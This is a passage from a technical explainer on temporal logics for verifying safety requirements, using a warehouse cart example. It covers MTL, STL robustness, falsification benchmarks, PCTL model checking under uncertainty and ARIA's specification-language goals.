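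The checking algorithm works through the formula from the inside out and marks the states in which each subformula holds. For example, AG EF docked means that the cart can still dock from every reachable state. On the original four-state cart, the algorithm marks *dock*, then *cruise*, which has a transition to *dock*, and then *meet* and *brake*, which have transitions to *cruise*. EF docked holds in all four states, so AG EF docked holds. AF docked fails because the cart can cruise forever. Each subformula needs one pass over the states and transitions, so the total time is proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula. For a million states and a formula of length 10, this takes on the order of 10 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10 billion for LTL. Satisfiability, by contrast, is EXPTIME-complete for CTL but PSPACE-complete for LTL.

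LTL cannot express AG EF docked. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen, and so cannot require that an action be possible. Suppose cart 1 can either stay in the aisle or go to the dock, and can return from the dock, while cart 2 can only stay in the aisle. AG EF docked is true of cart 1 and false of cart 2. But cart 2's only trajectory, staying in the aisle forever, is also a trajectory of cart 1, so any LTL formula that holds for cart 1 must also hold for cart 2. More generally, removing behaviours from a system preserves its LTL guarantees but may break a guarantee that something remains possible, such as "It is always possible to switch the system off". Even in CTL, that guarantee means only that some path leads to the off state, and that path may depend on choices the system itself makes.

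Conversely, LTL can express FG p, which CTL cannot. Suppose a cart is parked in bay A and may at any time drive to bay B, where it then stays forever. Every trajectory satisfies FG parked, because the cart either stays in bay A forever or ends up in bay B. The closest CTL formula, AF AG parked, requires every path to reach a state from which the cart can never move again. This formula is false because a cart that stays in bay A forever could still leave at any time, so it never reaches such a state. Logicians have proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to FG p. The logic CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, but checking it is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

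## Deadlines and measured quantities

LTL can express R2's two-second deadline only by counting steps, and the formula with nested X's was written for one reading a second. If the warehouse installs sensors that report ten times a second, the same formula requires the cart to slow down within 0.2 seconds, and expressing the original deadline takes up to 20 nested X's. If a log has an entry only when something changes, no fixed number of X's corresponds to two seconds.

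Atomic propositions also leave out how close the cart came, so G ¬breach treats a near miss and a collision alike. Two extensions of LTL deal with these problems. One attaches real-time intervals to the operators, and the other replaces atomic propositions with comparisons between measured quantities and thresholds.

### Metric temporal logic

Ron Koymans proposed metric temporal logic (MTL) in 1990. Every temporal operator carries an interval I of permitted delays. Write t + I for the interval shifted by t, so that for t = 2 and I = [0, 2] it is [2, 4]. For a trajectory w that assigns a state to every time t:

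- w, t ⊨ F_I φ if φ holds at some time in t + I.
- w, t ⊨ G_I φ if φ holds at every time in t + I.
- w, t ⊨ φ U_I ψ if ψ holds at some time t′ in t + I, and φ holds at every time between t and t′.

In metric temporal logic (MTL), with time in seconds, R2 becomes G(close → F_[0,2] slow), whatever the sensors' sampling rate. "The cart docks within ten minutes" becomes F_[0,600] docked. Over continuous time, MTL has no "next" operator (X).

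MTL has a state-based semantics, in which a trace gives the state at every instant, and an event-based semantics, in which a trace is a timed word. *On the Decidability and Complexity of Some Fragments of Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) defines a timed word as a sequence of pairs, each with a set of events and the time at which they occur. Suppose the cart docks at t=5 seconds and stays docked. "Docked after exactly 5.5 seconds" is true in the state-based semantics, but false in the event-based one if the log has no entry at 5.5 seconds.

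### Why exact times are a problem

The formula G(p → F_[5,5] q) means that whenever p holds, q holds exactly 5 seconds later. Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996) that satisfiability is undecidable for a state-based language that allows such constraints over dense time, where there is always another moment between any two.

Ouaknine and Worrell explain the cause in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* by encoding a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Any number of events can fit in one second of dense time, so the events of a single second can encode the machine's whole tape. Formulas of the form G(p → F_[1,1] p) copy each symbol into the next second, and further formulas change the few symbols near the machine's read-write head. The combined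 formula is satisfiable exactly if the machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

Measuring time in whole ticks of a digital clock makes satisfiability decidable but less accurately captures when events happen. Alur and colleagues point out that two events five ticks apart may be anywhere from about 4.1 to 5.9 time units apart.

Their own solution keeps dense time and bans intervals that consist of a single point. They call the result metric interval temporal logic (MITL). An engineer cannot write F_[5,5] q in MITL but can write F_(4.9,5.1) q, or use an even narrower interval. The tape encoding then fails, because an approximate copy can confuse symbols that lie closer together than the tolerance. MITL can even express one kind of exact timing, "the next q comes after exactly 5 seconds", as

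G_(0,5) ¬q ∧ F_(0,5] q

If no q occurs before five seconds and one occurs by five seconds, the first q comes at exactly five seconds. This does not allow the tape to be encoded again, because it rules out any earlier q.

Satisfiability for MITL is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory below 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input length. The complexity drops to PSPACE, the same as for LTL, if every interval either starts at 0 or has no upper end. Common deadlines have this form, including the [0, 2] in R2, but "between 2 and 4 seconds later" does not.

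For model checking, Alur and colleagues describe the system as a timed automaton, which is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same rate and can be reset to zero by a transition. One clock is enough to check R2. It starts when the cart is close and not slow, unless it is already running, and stops when the cart is slow. If it passes 2, the cart has violated R2. Clock values are real numbers, so a timed automaton has infinitely many configurations, but an algorithm can sort them into finitely many groups. It groups them by the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest constant that the automaton compares it with, and by the order of the fractional parts, because these determine which clock will reach a threshold next.

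The number of groups grows with the number of locations (the automaton's ordinary states), the factorial of the number of clocks and the product of the largest constants. Ten locations and three clocks with deadlines of up to 20 seconds give on the order of 10 × 3! × 20³ = 480,000 groups. Writing the same deadlines in tenths of a second raises the largest constants to 200 and the estimate to 480 million groups.

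*The cost of punctuality* notes that researchers long believed even the simplest exact timing constraint would make any linear-time logic undecidable. Ouaknine and Worrell disproved this in 2005 for MTL over finite timed words. In the event-based semantics, a formula is evaluated only at the times of events. It can require every p to have a copy one second later, but it cannot forbid a q that has no original one second earlier, because there may be no event at that earlier time at which to evaluate the formula. MTL can therefore describe only faulty Turing machines, whose tapes may acquire extra symbols. Adding operators that refer to the past allows formulas to forbid the extra symbols, which makes the logic undecidable.

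The problem is decidable but impractical to solve, because the running time is not primitive recursive and eventually outgrows even a tower of exponentials with n levels. Ouaknine and Worrell also proved that model checking over infinite timed words is decidable for a safety fragment of MTL that includes "q follows p after exactly 5 seconds". The ban on exact times is a minor restriction for most machines anyway, because no physical clock can confirm that a delay was exactly 5 seconds.

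### Signal temporal logic

All these costs concern questions about every possible trace. Checking a formula against a single log is cheap even when the formula contains exact times, and this is the main use of signal temporal logic (STL). Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 as MTL with numerical predicates, such as x < 1, in place of atomic propositions. One of their examples is a circuit whose signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

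G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(rise → F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1)

With d for the cart's distance to the nearest person and v for its speed, the first two warehouse requirements are

- R1: G_[0,5] (d ≥ 2)
- R2: G_[0,5] (d < 3.5 → F_[0,2] (v ≤ 0.5))

Both cover the five seconds of the log. As before, we assume the cart stays docked after t=5, so that the two-second windows starting at t=4 and t=5 have complete readings.

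Numerical predicates also make it possible to say by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), gave MTL such a quantitative semantics, and Donzé and Maler developed variants for real-valued signals in *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010). The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula at time t comes from its parts:

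- ρ(x ≥ c, t) = x(t) − c, and ρ(x ≤ c, t) = c − x(t)
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of the two
- ρ(G_I φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I
- ρ(F_I φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I
- ρ(φ U_I ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ in t + I, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ between t and t′

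"And" becomes a minimum because a conjunction holds only if its weakest part does. "Always" also becomes a minimum because it is a conjunction over time. "Or" and "eventually" become maxima because they need only one case to hold. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether the formula is satisfied.

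For R1, the margins d − 2 are 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 2 and 3, so the robustness is 0.5. R2 contains an implication, which is true if its left side is false or its right side is true, so the implication's robustness is the larger of d − 3.5 and the highest value of 0.5 − v in the next two seconds.

| Time (s) | d − 3.5 | Best 0.5 − v in the next 2 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
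| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The robustness of R2 is the minimum of the last column, 0.1. This minimum occurs at t=2, when the cart was close to someone and its only slow reading within the deadline was 0.4 m/s. The robustness of R1 ∧ R2 is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.1, also 0.1.

### What the number guarantees

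If every reading in the log changes by less than 0.1, the cart still satisfies R1 ∧ R2. When a distance or speed changes by less than 0.1, so does the margin of its predicate. Negation reverses the sign of a margin but leaves the size of the change the same. If several margins each change by less than 0.1, so does their minimum, because every new margin is above the old minimum minus 0.1 and the margin that used to be smallest is below the old minimum plus 0.1. The same argument works for a maximum. Applying these steps to each operator in turn shows that the formula's final value changes by less than 0.1. It started at 0.1, so it stays positive.

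The bound is tight in this case, since raising the speed at t=3 from 0.4 to 0.51 m/s makes R2 fail. For other formulas, the recursive rules underestimate robustness. For instance, "d ≥ 2 or d < 2" is true of every trajectory, so no disturbance can falsify it, yet at d = 2.5 the rules give it a robustness of only 0.5. The ideal measure would be the distance from a trajectory to the nearest one with the opposite verdict, but Fainekos and Pappas found in 2006 that this is hard to compute, and they used the recursive rules as an under-estimate.

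The guarantee applies to changes in the trajectory, and small disturbances can add up to a large change. If an uneven floor adds 0.05 m/s to the cart's speed every second, the cart is 0.15 m/s faster by t=3. Its speed is then 0.55 m/s and R2 fails, although each increase was only half the robustness.

To account for delays, Donzé and Maler also measured robustness in time. If all the speed readings arrived one second later, the reading of 0.4 m/s would fall at t=4, just within the deadline for t=2. With a two-second delay, R2 would fail.

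A log with gaps also doesn't show what happened between readings. The cart's distance fell from 6 m to 4 m in the first second, so it can change by at least 2 m/s. At that rate, the cart could have come within 1.75 m of a person between the readings of 3 m and 2.5 m, violating R1. In *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas give a method for testing continuous signals using only their samples. It requires a robustness larger than any change the signal can make between samples. With ten readings a second and a limit of 2 m/s, the distance can fall at most 0.1 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings. A sampled robustness of 0.5 would then establish that R1 held for the whole five seconds.

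### Mixed units and single moments

The robustness of R1 ∧ R2 is the smaller of 0.5 metres and 0.1 metres per second, a comparison with no physical meaning. If the warehouse records speed in centimetres per second, the 0.1 becomes 10 and the same log has a robustness of 0.5. The log still satisfies both requirements, but R1 now appears closer to being violated than R2.

Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity. Suppose the distance sensor is accurate to 0.25 m and the speed sensor to 0.02 m/s. The margin for R1 is then 2 times the sensor error, and the margin for R2 is 5 times, so R1 is more at risk from faulty readings. The formula does not specify the scale, so engineers have to choose it by judging which errors are likely.

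A minimum also depends only on the worst moment. R1 has a robustness of 0.5 because of the single reading at t=3. A cart that spent the whole trip 2.5 m from someone would have the same robustness, and so would one that kept 50 m away except for that one second. This makes robustness a poor guide for an algorithm that tries to improve a controller, since changes at any other moment don't affect the score.

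Researchers have proposed smoother measures. A common one replaces the minimum of the margins a₁, …, aₙ with

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ))

where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. Every reading now has some influence. For R1 and k = 10 the formula gives 0.499. For k = 1 it gives −0.27, a false alarm, because the log satisfies R1. The corresponding replacement for the maximum errs in the other direction. Three speed readings of 0.6 m/s never meet the limit of 0.5, and each has a margin of −0.1, but with k = 10 the smoothed maximum is about +0.01. A formula that combines both operators can therefore be wrong either way. The error per operator is at most ln(n)/k, so it shrinks as k grows, but then the worst moment dominates again.

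The mean of R1's six margins, 2.08, reflects the whole trip. But if the cart had come within 1 m of someone at t=3, the mean would still be 1.83, so a clear violation would look like a success.

Some variants restore the sign by using two formulas. If all margins are positive, they take the geometric mean of 1 + aᵢ and subtract 1; otherwise they average only the shortfalls. R1 then scores 1.85, and any violation scores below zero. The score no longer measures how large a disturbance the cart can tolerate, since a change of just over 0.5 m is still enough to violate R1. It also jumps at the boundary, approaching 1.67 as the reading at t=3 falls towards 2 m and then dropping to 0. An engineer who wants a guarantee must still compute the original minimum, even after using another measure to find or train the controller.

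### Searching for violations

If a negative robustness means a violation, then an algorithm can look for violations by making the robustness as small as possible. This is called falsification, and it needs only a simulator of the system:

1. Describe the inputs with a few numbers, such as the throttle position in each five-second segment.
2. Choose values for these numbers, run the simulation and compute the robustness of the resulting trajectory.
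3. If it is negative, stop and report the inputs as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, let an optimisation algorithm choose new values in the light of the results so far.

Developers of such tools compare them every year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which included eight tools. The test systems include a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars that follow one another, the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16 aircraft, a pacemaker and two neural-network controllers. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers checked most of the reported counterexamples with an independent program.

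The results below are the number of trials, out of ten, in which each entry found a violation using inputs in a format the organisers fixed. "Random" means inputs chosen uniformly at random.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed under 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Transmission: engine under 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
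| Transmission: if the engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays under 50 for 8 s | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Five cars: a safe gap keeps returning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the simulator and tests promising inputs on the real one. ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes for each requirement. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with feedback during a simulation about which behaviour is pushing the system towards a violation. It needed about 31 simulations on average to violate the first requirement. GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 for new inputs, given the requirement and the robustness of earlier attempts. On the same requirement, it found a violation in the first simulation in all ten trials, presumably because the prompt named the throttle and the brake, and full throttle is an obvious way to break a speed limit.

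The third requirement mixes units, which can hinder a search. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the highest road speed in the first eight seconds. The second number can never exceed 50, so when the highest engine speed is above 3,050 rpm, the robustness gives an optimiser no information about road speed. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee, which was built to avoid it by treating the parts of a formula separately, succeeded in all ten trials. Random search also succeeded in all ten, while ARIsTEO succeeded in only four, so using robustness to guide a search is not always better than searching at random.

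The fourth requirement nests three operators in the pattern □◇□: G_[0,65] F_[0,30] G_[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8), where y₄ and y₅ are the positions of two of the cars. At every moment of the first 65 seconds, a five-second period with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. A violation requires a 30-second stretch in which no such period begins, and 40 randomly chosen throttle and brake settings are unlikely to produce one.

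Sampling also caused problems for the tool FalCAuN, which converts signals into sequences of steps and then uses automata, much as for LTL. FalCAuN reported violations of the fourth requirement that the independent check did not confirm, and Khandait and colleagues attribute some of its unconfirmed results to behaviour between the observed points. They named no overall winner, partly because many tools did not attempt every requirement and some needed tuning for each one.

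A failed search does not prove that a system is safe. Random search ran 15,000 simulations of the five cars without finding a violation. This supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that fewer than 0.02 per cent of inputs in the chosen format cause one. Yet CRLFal found violations in eight out of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average. A search guided by robustness cannot support even this kind of statistical claim, because its simulations are not independent samples. It can also get stuck where every small change makes the score worse, and miss a violation elsewhere.

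One entry, Part-X, tried to estimate how much of the input space leads to violations. For the five cars, it found no violations in ten trials, and its upper limit for the violating share, at 95 per cent confidence, was zero to the precision reported. CRLFal and ForeSee did find violations, though these may occupy a share too small to show up in this estimate. A person or another machine that influences the inputs might still steer towards them.

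No entry found a violation by the steam condenser, whose neural-network controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. Its input has 20 segments in the fixed format, so trying only ten values for each would take 10²⁰ simulations. The controller might still fail at a value in between or with an input that changes more often. To rule out a violation, an engineer has to reason about all inputs at once, for example with reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach.

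## Probabilities and uncertain models

An engineer cannot prove that the warehouse cart satisfies R1 for every input, because in some trajectories a person steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead. The engineer may still be able to prove that such trajectories are rare. This requires a model that assigns probabilities to trajectories and a language that can set limits on those probabilities, as in "the chance of a collision in the next 100 steps is at most 0.001".

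### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a labelling function and, for every pair of states s and t, the probability Prob(s, t) of moving from s to t in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. The four-state cart from the explanation of LTL model checking becomes a Markov chain once its transitions have probabilities. A fifth state, *breach*, means that the cart has come within 2 m of someone.

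| From | To |
|---|---|
| cruise | cruise 0.7, meet 0.2, dock 0.1 |
| meet | brake 0.95, cruise 0.049, breach 0.001 |
| brake | cruise 1 |
| dock | dock 1 |
| breach | breach 1 |

The probability of a finite path is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the cart goes from *cruise* to *meet* to *brake* with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The basic events are sets of trajectories that share a given beginning, because a single infinite trajectory often has probability 0. For example, cruising forever has probability 0 because 0.7ⁿ approaches 0 as n grows. In the model without probabilities, that one trajectory was enough to refute "the cart eventually docks". In the model with probabilities, the cart ends up in *dock* or *breach* with probability 1.

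A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices by giving each state one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. In *meet*, for example, braking might have the probabilities in the table, while driving on leads to *cruise* with probability 0.99 and to *breach* with 0.01. Once a policy fixes the choices, every trajectory has a definite probability again. Parts of the surroundings, such as the people in the aisle, can also make choices, and a guarantee then has to hold under every policy they might follow.

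### PCTL and its checking algorithm

Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. It replaces the path quantifiers of CTL, "on every path" and "on some path", with a bound on a probability. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, give a grammar with state formulas φ and path formulas Φ:

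φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P(Φ) ⋈ r

Φ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U^≤k φ

Here ⋈ is a comparison such as ≥ or <, and r is a rational number between 0 and 1. P(Φ) ⋈ r holds in state s if a trajectory from s satisfies Φ with a probability p such that p ⋈ r. U^≤k is an "until" whose right-hand side must become true within k steps, and F and G are abbreviations as in LTL. The limit on collisions becomes P(F^≤100 collision) ≤ 0.001.

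The checking algorithm evaluates the innermost subformulas first, as for CTL. For each P(Φ) ⋈ r, it computes the probability of Φ from every state, then marks the states where the bound holds.

- For X φ, it adds up the probabilities of moving to a state marked with φ.
- For φ U^≤k ψ, it sets x₀(s) to 1 where ψ holds and to 0 elsewhere. It then computes x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_k. Where ψ holds the value stays 1, where neither φ nor ψ holds it stays 0, and everywhere else x_j(s) is the sum of Prob(s, t) · x_(j−1)(t) over all t.
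- For φ U ψ, the values satisfy the same equation without the indices. The algorithm first uses a graph search to find the states from which ψ is unreachable and sets their values to 0. The remaining linear equations then have exactly one solution.

Take P(¬breach U docked) ≥ 0.998 on the cart. *Dock* has the value 1 and *breach* the value 0. The equations for the other states are

x(cruise) = 0.7 x(cruise) + 0.2 x(meet) + 0.1

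x(meet) = 0.95 x(brake) + 0.049 x(cruise)

x(brake) = x(cruise)

Substituting gives x(meet) = 0.999 x(cruise), so x(cruise) = 0.1/0.1002, or about 0.998004. The formula holds in *cruise* but fails in *meet*, where the value is about 0.997. With a deadline of one, two or three steps, the values for *cruise* are 0.1, 0.17 and about 0.22.

For an MDP, each lower bound must hold under every policy, so at each state the algorithm takes the action with the smallest value. A cart that always drives on past people docks safely with probability 0.980, and one that always brakes, with probability 0.998. If the controller chooses the actions, its designer will want the largest value instead.

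A deadline can change which action is best. With two steps left, a cart in *meet* docks in time with probability 0.099 if it drives on and 0.0049 if it brakes. A policy that maximises the chance of docking by the deadline therefore drives on, which makes an immediate breach ten times as likely as braking would.

### What LTL costs on the same models

The number of arithmetic operations needed to check a PCTL formula is polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the model. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis worked out the computational complexity of LTL checking in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995).

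| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL | polynomial in model and formula | polynomial in model and formula |
| LTL with probability 1 | linear in model, exponential in formula | quadratic in model, doubly exponential in formula |

For Markov chains the LTL problem is PSPACE-complete, just as it is without probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis solve it without building an automaton. Their algorithm takes an innermost temporal subformula and computes its probability from each state. If that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the algorithm splits the state into two copies, one for the trajectories that go on to satisfy the subformula and one for those that do not. It then treats the subformula as an atomic proposition and repeats the process with the next one. Each round can double the number of states, so the chain can grow exponentially with the size of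 the formula. The same technique gives the exact probability of the formula in time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula.

This method fails for an MDP because the probability of a subformula depends on the policy. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use automata for MDPs, but ordinary Büchi automata can give wrong answers when the model is probabilistic. Take the formula X p ∨ X ¬p, which is true of every trace. An automaton for it might guess at step 0 whether p will be true at step 1. For each trace, one of the two guesses is right, so the automaton correctly accepts every trace. But if a coin toss decides whether p is true at step 1, a guess made before the toss is right only half the time, and the product of the model and the automaton gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

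Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use automata that they call "almost" deterministic to avoid the problem. Converting an ordinary Büchi automaton with n states to this form can produce about 2ⁿ states, and n may already be exponential in the length of the formula. They also prove that the verification problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no construction can avoid this growth in the worst case.

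PCTL is cheaper because every temporal operator has its own probability bound, and this changes what engineers can express. Suppose they want R2, that the cart slows within two steps whenever it is close to someone, to hold for a whole trip with probability 0.999. That is a probability of one LTL formula, G(close → (slow ∨ X slow ∨ XX slow)). The natural PCTL version is

P(G(close → P(F^≤2 slow) ≥ q)) ≥ 0.999

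with some number q for the inner bound. If the brakes act too late in 1 per cent of encounters, the formula holds for q = 0.99 no matter how many people the cart meets. Yet after 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. For q = 1, the formula counts every encounter as a failure, even the 99 per cent in which the cart slows in time. The logic PCTL* allows a probability bound on any LTL formula, but checking it is at least as hard as checking LTL.

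### Consistency of probabilistic requirements

An engineer with a list of requirements may want to know whether any model could meet them all, which a polynomial-time check of a given model does not determine. Algorithms can decide whether such a model exists for requirements written in LTL or CTL, but the question remained open for 30 years for PCTL.

PCTL differs from LTL and CTL in that some of its satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. Let a mean "the cart has broken down" and consider

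P(G(¬a ∧ P(F a) > 0)) > 0

For this to hold, the cart must have some chance of never breaking down, even though a breakdown remains possible at every moment. In a finite chain, if a breakdown always remains possible, the chance of one within some fixed number of steps never falls below a certain positive value, so a breakdown eventually happens with probability 1. In an infinite chain, the risk at each step can shrink from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16 and so on, and the cart then runs forever with probability about 0.58.

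*The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a finite model. A program can still confirm that one exists by checking for models with one state, then two, then three, because each check is decidable, but it runs forever if there is no finite model. Chodil and Kučera's 2025 paper shows that deciding whether a formula has any model, finite or infinite, is "highly undecidable", even when the formula's only temporal operators are F and G. A machine that could look up the answer to every halting problem still could not decide it.

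The proof encodes a counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. A state of the Markov chain represents a counter value by a pair of probabilities. A fixed pair represents 0, and a function Inc turns the pair for n into the pair for n+1. This encoding is difficult because PCTL formulas depend on averages. Several states that represent no number could take the place of a state that represents 5 if their probabilities average to the same pair.

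Chodil and Kučera therefore chose Inc so that the pairs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are corners of a convex shape. A corner is never an average of other points in the shape, and a further condition in the formula excludes points outside the shape. The resulting formula is satisfiable if and only if the machine has a run that returns to certain instructions infinitely often.

Consequently, no proof system can derive all valid PCTL formulas and only those. When engineers revise a specification, a proof that their system satisfies the old version also covers the new version if the old one implies it. But some true implications between PCTL formulas will have no derivation. The engineers can instead check the new version directly against their model, which takes polynomial time if the model is a finite Markov chain.

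Chodil and Kučera also list decidable cases. If every probability bound is one of =0, >0, =1 and <1, satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, as for CTL. An algorithm can also decide whether a formula has a finite model if the formula's truth depends only on a bounded number of steps at the start of each trajectory, as with "at most 0.001 within 100 steps".

Designing a controller is harder than checking a model. Chodil and Kučera cite an earlier result that no algorithm can decide whether a finite MDP has a policy under which a given PCTL formula holds. A single policy has to satisfy all the nested probability bounds together. Checking an MDP against PCTL avoids this difficulty because it treats each bound separately.

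### When the probabilities are uncertain

Suppose that the chance of a collision is 0.00001 in each step, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one collision in 100 steps is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995

which meets the bound of 0.001. The margin is tiny, since the bound fails as soon as the chance per step exceeds about 0.000010005. Nobody knows the risk of a collision to four significant figures.

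If the engineers know only that the chance per step lies between 0.000005 and 0.00002, the result lies between about 0.0005 and 0.002, so the bound fails in the worst case. Tests can narrow the range, but slowly. A run of 150,000 independent steps without a collision supports an upper limit of 0.00002 with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.00001 takes about 300,000 such steps, or 83 hours of driving at one step per second.

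An interval Markov chain has a range in place of each transition probability. Any probabilities within the ranges are allowed, provided that those out of each state add up to 1. In *meet*, for example, the ranges might be 0.9 to 0.98 for *brake*, 0.01 to 0.08 for *cruise* and 0.0005 to 0.002 for *breach*. The verifier looks for the least favourable choice:

1. Give every next state its lower limit. These add up to 0.9105, which leaves 0.0895 to distribute.
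2. Raise the worst next state, *breach*, to its upper limit of 0.002. This uses 0.0015.
3. Distribute the remaining 0.088 among the other states, always starting with the worst. Here *brake* and *cruise* have the same value, so the order does not matter.

With these probabilities, the cart docks without a breach with probability 0.1/0.1004, or about 0.996. This is below the required 0.998, which the original numbers met.

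A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The ranges for *meet* define one. Credal sets can also express constraints that separate ranges cannot, such as "a breach is at most a hundredth as likely as braking in time". Convexity makes the worst case easy to find. The expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under the distributions being mixed, so if the set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the worst case is at a corner. The verifier can therefore treat the corners as actions of the surroundings and use the algorithm for MDPs.

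This calculation uses the worst-case probabilities for each state separately. If one unknown quantity affects several states, the result can be too pessimistic. Suppose a failure requires an event of probability p followed by one of probability 1 − p, and p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The product is at most 0.25, but taking the worst case for each event separately gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The error can only overstate the risk, because choosing the values separately only adds distributions to the set.

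Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using sets of possibilities to model people, because human behaviour may be too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable. The world model would allow a class of behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them. If the class is wide enough, the guarantee becomes worthless. For example, if the chance of a collision could be as high as 0.001 per step, the worst-case chance over 100 steps is about 9.5 per cent.

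A Bayesian engineer would assign probabilities to the possible values and average over them. With an 80 per cent chance that the risk per step is 0.000005 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.00002, the average risk over 100 steps is about 0.0008, which meets the bound. If the two values are equally likely, it is about 0.00125, which doesn't. Verification against the worst member doesn't use these probabilities, so the cart fails in both cases. Averaging makes better use of good evidence for the probabilities, but if they are guesses, so is the resulting guarantee.

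### The language that ARIA wants

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme calls for a language that combines these kinds of uncertainty. Its 2024 call defined correctness as a bound on the probability of harmful outcomes that holds "for all models in the class", and recommended credal sets as a baseline. ARIA wanted the language to cover about 20 kinds of model, from differential equations to MDPs, and prioritised concise descriptions of systems over fast computation.

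For specifications, the call set a modest first target. The language "could" support certificates for linear inequalities between the probabilities of predicates at different times, joined by "and" and "or" and holding for all values of some variables. It "may" also support a richer probabilistic temporal logic. One specification in the modest fragment is

P(docked at t = 600) ≥ 0.95 ∧ P(close at t = 300) ≤ 2 · P(close at t = 100)

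for every starting position of the cart. To check it, a verifier needs only the distribution of the state at each of the three times, which it can compute step by step from the start. If the model is uncertain, it can compute a set of possible distributions for each time.

However, these distributions do not show whether the same trajectories are unsafe at different times. Consider two carts on trips of 100 steps:

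- Cart A follows someone at a distance of 1.5 m for the whole trip, on one trip in 1,000.
- Cart B comes too close for a single step, on one trip in 10, and each of the 100 steps is equally likely.

Both carts have a 0.001 probability of being too close at each of the trip's 100 steps. The probability of a violation over the whole trip is 0.001 for cart A and 0.1 for cart B. A bound of 0.001 at each step therefore permits a total risk of up to 0.1. To guarantee a total risk of at most 0.001 with per-step bounds, the engineer would have to require 0.00001 at each step, and cart A would fail even though its total risk is only 0.001.

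The solution is to add to the state a flag that switches on at the first violation and never switches off. The specification P(flag at t = 100) ≤ 0.001 is in ARIA's fragment and limits the risk over the whole trip. The same method works for any LTLf formula on trips of fixed length. The model runs the formula's deterministic automaton alongside the system, and the specification limits the probability that the automaton ends in a rejecting state. This makes the model larger, since the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

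Flags cannot express requirements without a deadline, such as "the cart eventually docks with probability 0.99". They also cannot directly express nested probabilities, as in "at every moment, the operator has at least a 99 per cent chance of stopping the cart within five steps". An engineer would first have to find the states where the inner claim holds and turn that set into a predicate, as the PCTL algorithm does.

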